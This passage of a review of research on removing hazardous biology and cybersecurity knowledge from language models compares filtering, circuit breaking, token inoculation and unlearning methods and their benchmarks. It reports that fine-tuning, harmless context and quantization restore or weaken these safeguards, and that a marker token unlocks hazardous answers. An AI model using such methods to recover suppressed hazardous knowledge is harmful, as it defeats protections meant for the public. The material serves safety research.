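Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, prevented the models from using the summaries. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended not to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it, but fine-tuning on threat-related text overcame this protection too. Circuit breaking must also make the models less useful to legitimate users, since a scientist who pastes in a paper on a hazardous subject presumably wants the model to be able to use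 it.

Companies that run models on their own servers might see a model's ability to use supplied information as an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. The same model could then serve all users, although the company would still have to decide whom to trust.

### Losses that general tests can miss

O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to abilities unrelated to biology. Their evidence on biology itself is more limited. They tested high-school and college biology separately and report those results only in a chart. They left virology and medical genetics out of the retention tests because these subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. That is a reasonable way to avoid counting intended losses as damage, but the study therefore cannot show how much ordinary virology the models kept.

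The discarded documents included a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and a study of gene regulation in patients with hepatitis B. A gastroenterologist or liver specialist could notice the absence of such material, but it would hardly affect scores on a school or college biology exam.

Small changes in the general scores are also hard to interpret. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the score rose from 47% without a filter to 54% with the weaker filter. Removing text about viruses is unlikely to improve reading comprehension by seven points. The gain may come from the replacement documents or from chance differences between training runs, and either could also hide a modest loss elsewhere.

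A weak model is poorly suited to measuring the loss of specialist skill. The unfiltered model scored only 45% on MMLU, so it probably had little research-level skill to lose. Measuring how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to a virologist would require a capable model and realistic tasks, such as finding the flaw in a harmless experiment or explaining an unexpected result.

AI companies have published little that would show how far hazardous knowledge can be separated from general expertise. Several said publicly in 2025 that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. *Mark, Don't Erase* cites two other studies of filtering, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers and a 2026 study by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, who filter individual tokens. The paper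 objects that developers who filter have to retrain the model whenever the definition of hazardous text changes.

### Why a clean dataset does not make a clean edit

Even if hazardous text is easy to find in a training dataset, its effects may be impossible to isolate in the trained model. Bogen and colleagues compare a training dataset to a database, from which an engineer can delete a record, but a trained network has no such records.

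The arithmetic of training shows why. If $\theta_t$ is the model's weights before it reads document $x_t$, an ordinary training step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x_t;\theta_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each update depends on the current weights, and so on every document the model has already read. Removing one document would therefore change all the later updates as well.

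Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each document moves it halfway towards a target. The first document has a target of 4 and moves the weight to 2. The second has a target of 2, so it changes nothing. If the model had trained only on the second document, the weight would end at 1. But if an engineer subtracts the first document's update from the finished model, the weight returns to 0, which also removes what the model would have learned from the second document.

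Filtering also doesn't need to be as precise as unlearning. The filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an article on a cancelled basketball tournament. This did little harm, because a model can learn about oil and basketball from thousands of other documents. An unlearning method that weakened the model's representation of oil prices would damage that knowledge regardless of which documents it came from.

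The filtered models show that a model can be good at general tasks without knowing most of the hazardous facts, but not that an ordinary model can be edited to become like them. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking on the unfiltered model after training. In the first tests, it worked about as well as filtering and had similarly small effects on general ability. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology. The edited model had evidently kept much of the knowledge.

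SGTM avoids some of this difficulty by confining biology knowledge to a removable part of the network during training. It does not help with models already trained in the usual way.

### Marking hazardous sentences

Two methods from 2026 start with hazardous and harmless material that is closely related. One of them, token inoculation from *Mark, Don't Erase*, leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and is meant to control when the model expresses it.

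The method first scores every sentence in WMDP's biology forget corpus for hazard. A sentence scores higher if its wording is closer to sentences about laboratory manipulation than to sentences about patients and public health. The developer puts a special marker before the high-scoring sentences, about 40% of the total, and trains the model further on the marked text. During fine-tuning, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker precedes the answer and to refuse them when the marker is absent, as it always is for ordinary users.

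The method relies on a model refusing more precisely when it knows what it is refusing. To test this, the researchers varied the share of marked answers in the fine-tuning data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge also separated hazardous from harmless questions better, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This moderate correlation is the opposite of what a developer would expect if removing knowledge were the best way to make a model both safe and useful.

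The table shows percentages of correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B, with the share of questions it refused in brackets.

| | Original model | Trained model, no marker | Trained model, with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 79.2 (0) | 10.1 (86.3) | 80.4 (0) |
| MMLU biology | 89.6 (0) | 66.4 (20.4) | 84.9 (0) |
| MMLU virology | 53.6 (0) | 45.2 (25.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| MMLU non-science subjects | 79.4 (0.2) | 89.2 (0.1) | 89.1 (0) |

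The last column shows that the model had kept nearly all its biology knowledge, including the hazardous part. Ordinary users still lost access to some of the harmless knowledge, because the model refused a fifth of the general biology questions and a quarter of the virology questions. Accuracy on non-science subjects rose by almost ten points, so an average over all subjects would hide much of this loss.

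In the main comparison, which used a different prompt format, token inoculation reduced the WMDP score to 17.9% and kept an average of 74.2% on the MMLU subjects. RMU's results were close, at 22.9% and 72.7%. Refusal training without the marked answers cut the WMDP score to 1.9%, but the MMLU average fell to 47.9%.

The paper also measured how similar the two kinds of question are inside the model. It reduced the 5,120 activation values for each question to the two dimensions in which they varied most. In those two dimensions, 43% of the virology questions lay within the region containing 90% of the WMDP questions. This is direct evidence of overlap, though questions that are close in two dimensions may be far apart in the others. The model could still distinguish many of the virology questions from the WMDP questions, since it refused 97 of the 166 virology questions after ordinary refusal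 training but 33 after token inoculation.

Developers partly decide where the hazardous region ends. When the researchers marked only 25% of the sentences, more hazardous knowledge remained available, and when they marked 86%, the model lost more virology. The scoring is also crude. The marked sentence in the paper's own example explains which immune cells control the Epstein–Barr virus, which is ordinary immunology. The method also offers no protection if an attacker obtains the weights, because the hazardous knowledge stays in them.

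### Protecting the nearest harmless questions

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* changes the weights but tries to protect the harmless questions most similar to the hazardous ones. Its data come in pairs, with a hazardous request and a harmless one from the same field. The method runs 2,076 of the harmless requests through the model and finds the main directions of their activations. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the projection

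$$P=I-VV^{\top}$$

removes everything that lies along them. The method then allows only changes to the weights of the form $\Delta W\,P$. For a harmless activation $h$ that lies entirely along the protected directions, $Ph=0$, so

$$(W+\Delta W\,P)\,h=Wh$$

and that layer's output stays exactly the same. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of projection on TOFU, but here the protected material comes from the hazardous topic's closest harmless neighbours. In practice, the protected directions covered 95% of the activations' strength, so changes could still affect the remaining 5%.

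The method increased refusals in some models. Qwen3.5-4B complied with 22.5% of the hazardous requests before the change and 3.9% afterwards, and it still complied with all the harmless ones. But this 100% "boundary accuracy" on harmless requests counts any answer that isn't a refusal, so a model that answered every harmless question wrongly would get the same score. SmolLM3-3B, which had almost never refused anything, did not learn to refuse.

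The hazardous knowledge mostly remained in Qwen3.5-4B, whose accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy fell much further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also dropped, from 52.4% to 32.3%. The only other test of retained knowledge was the overall MMLU score, with no separate results for biology or computer security. The experiments therefore give no evidence that the method preserves biological expertise, although pathogen research is one of the paper's motivating cases.

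Harmless context also weakened the refusals. When the researchers put one harmless question and answer from the same field before each hazardous request, Qwen3.5-4B's compliance after unlearning rose from 1.5% to 15.8%. The original model's compliance also rose, from 17.9% to 37.4%.

The paper's measurements of the protected space may be more informative than its unlearning results. In the layers that the method changed, harmless requests took up only about 8% of the available dimensions, which seems to leave plenty of room for removing hazardous knowledge, but this share depends on how many harmless requests the developer includes. In the middle and later layers, where the researchers tested this, the share rose from 4.0% with 10 requests to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. It grew more slowly than the number of requests but was still rising at 500, and a working microbiologist's expertise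 covers far more than 500 questions.

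## Whether results on stand-ins carry over to hazardous targets

Even if hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from ordinary expertise than an invented author's biography, results on the biography could still be useful. The method that does best on a stand-in might also do best on dual-use science, and its score might indicate how much damage to expect. Few experiments test this directly. Most papers change the base model, the questions and the scoring along with the target, so a method can do better or worse on another benchmark for reasons unrelated to the target.

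### Harry Potter and hazardous science under similar conditions

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* provides the closest comparison. The researchers removed knowledge of Harry Potter, biosecurity and cybersecurity from the same two models with the same three methods. These were RMU, representation rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). RR is the circuit-breaking method that O'Brien and colleagues also used, and ELM trains a model to write about a topic as a non-expert would. The researchers tested all three targets with four-option questions and used Wikitext as the retain set throughout. For each target, they searched the same grid of settings and averaged the results of the best three.

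They also made each target's forget set in the same way. Given only the subject's name, GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into ten areas. For each area, it listed 20 points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, then wrote five textbook chapters on each point. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

The table shows the results with these generated textbooks. "Removed" is the share of above-chance accuracy the model lost on the target. "Ability" is the average percentage change in scores on school maths problems, trivia and MMLU.

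| Model and method | Harry Potter: removed | Ability | Biosecurity: removed | Ability | Cybersecurity: removed | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 99% | −1% | 86% | −9% | 100% | −2% |
| Mistral-7B, RR | – | – | 84% | −10% | 100% | −2% |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 76% | −4% | 79% | −23% | 91% | −7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 98% | −2% | 47% | 0% | 93% | −9% |
| Llama-3-8B, RR | 99% | +1% | 72% | −4% | 97% | 0% |

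The table omits some of the paper's figures because its Harry Potter results repeat one row's accuracy figures in two places, and some of its figures for ELM on Llama 3 contradict each other. Llama 3's starting score on the cybersecurity questions, about 47%, follows from the paper's summary scores.

The ELM results on Mistral are the most informative because ELM removed about the same share of Harry Potter and biosecurity knowledge. Removing the Harry Potter knowledge reduced the model's general ability by 4%, compared with 23% for biosecurity. On Llama 3, RMU did no damage when applied to biosecurity, but only because it left more than half of that knowledge in place. The results for cybersecurity were much closer to those for Harry Potter than to those for biosecurity, so a single prediction can't cover all hazardous knowledge.

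A different forget set can reverse the result. The researchers also used excerpts from the novels to remove Harry Potter knowledge, and WMDP's scientific papers to remove biosecurity knowledge. With these texts, RMU removed 77% of Llama 3's Harry Potter knowledge but reduced its general ability by 34%, with maths accuracy falling from 75% to 21%. It removed 94% of the biosecurity knowledge and reduced general ability by only 4%. Novels consist largely of ordinary English, so disrupting a model's activations on them probably disrupts much of its other language processing too. On Mistral, RR with the scientific papers removed 93% of the biosecurity knowledge without reducing general ability, and accuracy in college biology fell only from 73% to 70%. The choice of forget text can therefore affect how much general ability a model loses more than the choice between fiction and biosecurity does.

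The order of the methods was more stable than the amount of damage. On the paper's score, which combines forgetting and retention, the generated textbooks put RR first, RMU second and ELM third in five of the six combinations of model and target. The exception was biosecurity on Mistral, where RMU beat RR by less than a point. With the original texts, however, RR ranked first on Harry Potter but last on cybersecurity in Mistral, where the model's maths accuracy dropped from 50% to 4%. A matching order among only three methods is also weak evidence, since two random orders would match one time in six.

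The combined scores do not carry over between targets because they depend on the percentage fall in accuracy, and accuracy that starts close to chance cannot fall as far. On Mistral, a perfect method that lowered accuracy to 25% without any damage would score 32.6 for Harry Potter and 19.9 for cybersecurity.

General ability is also an incomplete measure of damage. When RR removed cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral using the generated textbook, general ability fell by only 2%, but accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 66% to 34%. The researchers did not test any subject close to Harry Potter, so their results cannot show whether damage to knowledge related to the stand-in predicts the same kind of damage in science.

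### Rankings on TOFU and WMDP

Rankings allow a comparison between benchmarks that use different scales. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. (If methods tie, they share the average rank, and the calculation needs a small correction.)

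Kim and colleagues tested six methods on TOFU and WMDP. The table ranks the methods by forget quality on TOFU's 5% task for three sizes of Llama 3, and by how much they lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's questions.

| Method | TOFU, 1B model | TOFU, 3B model | TOFU, 8B model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMU | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
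| SimNPO | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient difference | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| NPO | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| LUNAR | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| *Agreement with biology* | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.09 | | 0.83 |
| *Agreement with cybersecurity* | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.83 | |

For the 8-billion-parameter model and biology, the differences in rank are 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/210 = 0.09. TOFU would have predicted the order on biology almost perfectly for the smallest model, but hardly at all for the largest. A developer who chose LUNAR for the largest model because it came second on TOFU would have chosen the method that removed the least hazardous knowledge.

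These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six methods. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one of the six comparisons does. TULIP also raises the agreement because it ranks first everywhere. Among the five older methods alone, the three correlations with biology are 0.89, 0.36 and −0.60.

TOFU rankings also vary between models, with correlations ranging from 0.33 to 0.83 across the three Llama models. A low correlation between TOFU and WMDP is therefore weak evidence that hazardous knowledge behaves differently, since changing the model alone can produce a low correlation.

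Kim and colleagues tested PISTOL, which uses invented contracts, on three other models. Its rankings of methods agree slightly more consistently with the two WMDP rankings, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.72. This may be because PISTOL makes a method separate facts about the same companies, which resembles the problem in science more than separating facts about unrelated authors does. But too few methods were tested to show that PISTOL is the better predictor.

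*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a second set of rankings, comparing five existing methods with two new ones that penalise the model's most confident alternative answers as well as the original one. All seven methods brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing, at 26 to 31%, but general knowledge varied widely, with MMLU scores from 43 to 55%. The methods' ranking by MMLU score after WMDP unlearning correlates with their ranking by the paper's overall score on TOFU's 5% task at 0.82, 0.47 and 0.73 for the three Llama models. Without the two new methods, the correlations fall to 0.67, 0.37 and 0.53.

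Part of this agreement arises because papers that introduce a method commonly report that it wins on every benchmark. Shkabrii and colleagues found that their method, PINT, was the best or within 1% of the best in six of eight settings, including tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. PINT may be better in general, but researchers also know how to get the most out of their own methods. To reduce this problem, Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 combinations of settings, using roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. They also compared each method's whole range of trade-offs, because the rule for choosing one model from each method's runs can change which method appears best.

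RMU's results vary with the experimental setup, even when the model and questions are the same. On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 31% in the original WMDP paper and 29% in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, but only to 45% in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Their version also lost more accuracy on MMLU. They used retain texts closer to the hazardous material, which may explain the difference. The 16-percentage-point gap between the highest and lowest results is larger than most of the gaps between methods in either of the newer papers.

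### What changes along with the target

When a method moves from TOFU to WMDP, much more changes than the subject. These were the conditions in the experiments by Shkabrii and colleagues:

| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-2-7B or ICLM-7B | Zephyr-7B |
| Questions | Written answers, same questions as in training | Written answers about articles or novels | Four options, written separately from the forget texts |
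| Measure of forgetting | Word overlap | Word overlap | Accuracy |
| Goal | Match the reference model | Match the reference model | Guess at 25% |
| Measure of retention | Nine scores on authors and world facts | Questions about other texts from the retain collection | MMLU |

The method also differs somewhat between benchmarks. PINT updated every layer of the model on TOFU, but only parts of three layers on WMDP. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports ten passes over the data for TOFU and 125 training steps at a lower learning rate for WMDP. Researchers have good reasons to adjust a method for each benchmark, but the results then show what it can achieve when tuned for a particular target. They give little evidence of how well settings chosen on a stand-in would work on hazardous knowledge.

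The difference in goals can reverse a ranking even without entanglement. TOFU's forget quality falls if a model has forgotten too little, but also if its answers have become stranger than those of a model that never knew the facts. WMDP has no reference model, so papers usually count lower accuracy as better. In the clearest example, gradient difference came last or joint last in Kim and colleagues' TOFU rankings with the two larger models, but third on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Dorna and colleagues had found that it overshoots the reference model by a wide margin on TOFU. This excessive forgetting could count against the method on TOFU but in its favor on WMDP.

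NPO may appear to forget more about invented authors than it does. Li, Wang and colleagues asked a model what language an invented author usually writes in. Before unlearning, it said that she wrote in English "to reach a global audience". After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, so the usual scores suggested that the model had forgotten the fact. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, and the researchers found that much of it went to paraphrases. A language model used as a judge rated NPO's answers much closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's answers were. NPO loses this advantage on WMDP, because rewording an answer does not affect the score on a multiple-choice question.

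Scores can fail to carry over even between two hazardous subjects. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, removing biology lowered the MMLU score by 6 to 11 points, depending on the method, while removing cybersecurity lowered it by 0.3 to 3 points. This is probably partly because Zephyr-7B knew less about cybersecurity to begin with. Using PINT, Shkabrii and colleagues reduced Llama-3-70B's accuracy on cybersecurity from 53.0% to 27.6% with a loss of only 0.2 points on MMLU, which suggests that removing cybersecurity may not always do much damage to other knowledge. However, they did not report separate results for computer security, the MMLU subject most likely to be affected.

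### Recoverable knowledge on every kind of target

One finding that carries over well is that unlearned knowledge often remains in the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish removal from suppression. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then asked it about others that could not be inferred from the first group. If the model could also answer questions about the second group, it must have kept the information.

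For facts learned in pretraining, this brought accuracy back to 88% of its level before unlearning. Deeb and Roger also tested facts injected by fine-tuning, using random birthdays of invented people, which a model cannot guess. Their results suggest that tests on injected facts may overestimate how well unlearning resists recovery when the knowledge comes from pretraining. This supports the critics of stand-ins on whether removal lasts, which is a separate question from how much removal damages other knowledge.

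*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that a small amount of further training on loosely related material could reverse much of the unlearning on TOFU, Harry Potter and WMDP alike. These results fit those of Lynch and colleagues on the Harry Potter model, and the WMDP team's finding that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge that RMU had apparently removed.

Ordinary changes to a model can also weaken unlearning. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory. When Kim and colleagues reduced the precision to 4 bits, TULIP's forget quality on TOFU's 5% task fell from 0.89 to 0.30, although 8-bit weights made no clear difference. A developer would not learn about this decline from the standard score, though 0.30 still passes the test.

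For recoverability, a failure on a stand-in is more informative than a success. If a method leaves an invented author's biography in the weights, a developer has little reason to expect it to erase virology. But virology might still be recoverable even when the biography is not, because the model learned virology from far more text and in many more contexts.

### Physics, law and economics as targets

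Harmless targets can also be closely related to knowledge the model should keep. When the WMDP team removed physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B, related subjects lost between about 20% and 75% of their above-chance accuracy. This falls within the range for subjects related to the hazardous targets, which lost between 11% (college biology) and 97% (virology).

In the law experiment, the overall MMLU score also did not reflect most of the damage to jurisprudence, and the same problem matters for hazardous knowledge. A researcher could use law and jurisprudence to test whether a method protects closely related knowledge, and publish every question and answer.

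*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* used the three subjects to compare RMU with seven other methods, including its own. Its method looks for unsupported statements in a model's answers and weakens the parts of the network that produced them. Jurisprudence fell from 71.3% before unlearning to 48.9% with this method and 37.0% with RMU. This suggests that better methods can reduce the damage on entangled targets, as they do on isolated ones.

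After unlearning with the paper's own method, the model scored 14.2% on the economics questions. The paper counts lower scores as better, but a model that had lost the knowledge should get about 25% by guessing. A much lower score suggests that the model still recognises many of the right answers and avoids them, or fails to choose a valid option. The same method also raised the econometrics score from 45.6% to 52.7%, and there is no obvious reason why removing economics knowledge would do that. Only three of the paper's methods appear in both its TOFU results and its school-subject results. They rank in the same order on both, but three methods are too few to show that one benchmark predicts the other.

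School subjects have several properties that TOFU lacks. Models learn them in pretraining, from many sources, and existing exams cover both the target subject and related ones. The textbook generator from *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* could also produce a forget set for each subject from its name alone, so an experimenter could change the subject while keeping the type of text fixed.

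School subjects are imperfect stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, however. A developer would want to remove a small part of virology and keep the rest, whereas these experiments removed a whole field. Removing a narrow speciality, such as the chemistry of dyes, while keeping the rest of organic chemistry would be a closer match. School subjects also lack an affordable reference model, so nobody can say how much jurisprudence a model would know if it had never been trained on law.

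### Measurement or entanglement

Thaker and colleagues' criticism of unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU, Harry Potter and WMDP, casts doubt on all comparisons between stand-ins and hazardous targets. They argue that these benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and misleading at worst. Of the 72 papers they surveyed, 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A method can do well on such a test by learning to tell the two sets apart, without removing any knowledge.

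TOFU makes it especially easy to suppress the targeted answers without changing the model. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of an author to be forgotten and replaces the output with a refusal if it finds one. The filter caught every question about these authors on the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% of them on the 10% task, where it missed one that gave only a last name. It left every answer about retained authors intact.

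They then put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in the same prompt. The retrained reference model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly, as it should. Preference optimisation, which had preserved retained authors well on separate questions, often refused to answer either. ECO, the classifier-based method, sometimes refused and sometimes revealed information about the forgotten author. Gradient ascent had scored lower on retained authors to begin with, but its score hardly fell. A slight change in the form of the questions therefore changed how the methods compared, even though the target and the model stayed the same.

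The experiment that inserted the name of a virus into harmless questions showed that WMDP is similarly fragile. If both benchmarks depend so heavily on how researchers ask the questions, a method could do well on TOFU and badly on WMDP because of the tests alone. The large differences in RMU's scores between papers, and the weak agreement between TOFU rankings on different models, are further evidence that this could happen. Low rank correlations alone therefore do not show that hazardous knowledge is more entangled.

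But measurement does not explain everything. Thaker and colleagues also tried filtering on WMDP. A classifier trained on the forget and retain texts did no better than chance at recognising the test questions. After they trained it on half of the test questions, filtering lowered accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity questions only from 44.0% to 39.8%, while accuracy in chemistry fell from 45.8% to 34.8%. Filtering therefore did little for cybersecurity, although it almost perfectly solves TOFU. One likely reason is that the fictional authors in TOFU have names that appear nowhere else, whereas a question about attacking a computer uses much the same words as one about defending it.

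Scoring also doesn't easily explain the damage to neighbouring subjects. In the experiments on law and hazardous biology, the researchers tested the same model on the same questions before and after unlearning, and its accuracy in jurisprudence and virology fell sharply. The choice of test questions and retain set may explain part of this, but ELM's results on Mistral suggest that the target itself can matter. With the same model, question format, retain set and type of forget text, removing a similar share of the knowledge reduced general ability nearly six times as much for biosecurity as for Harry Potter.
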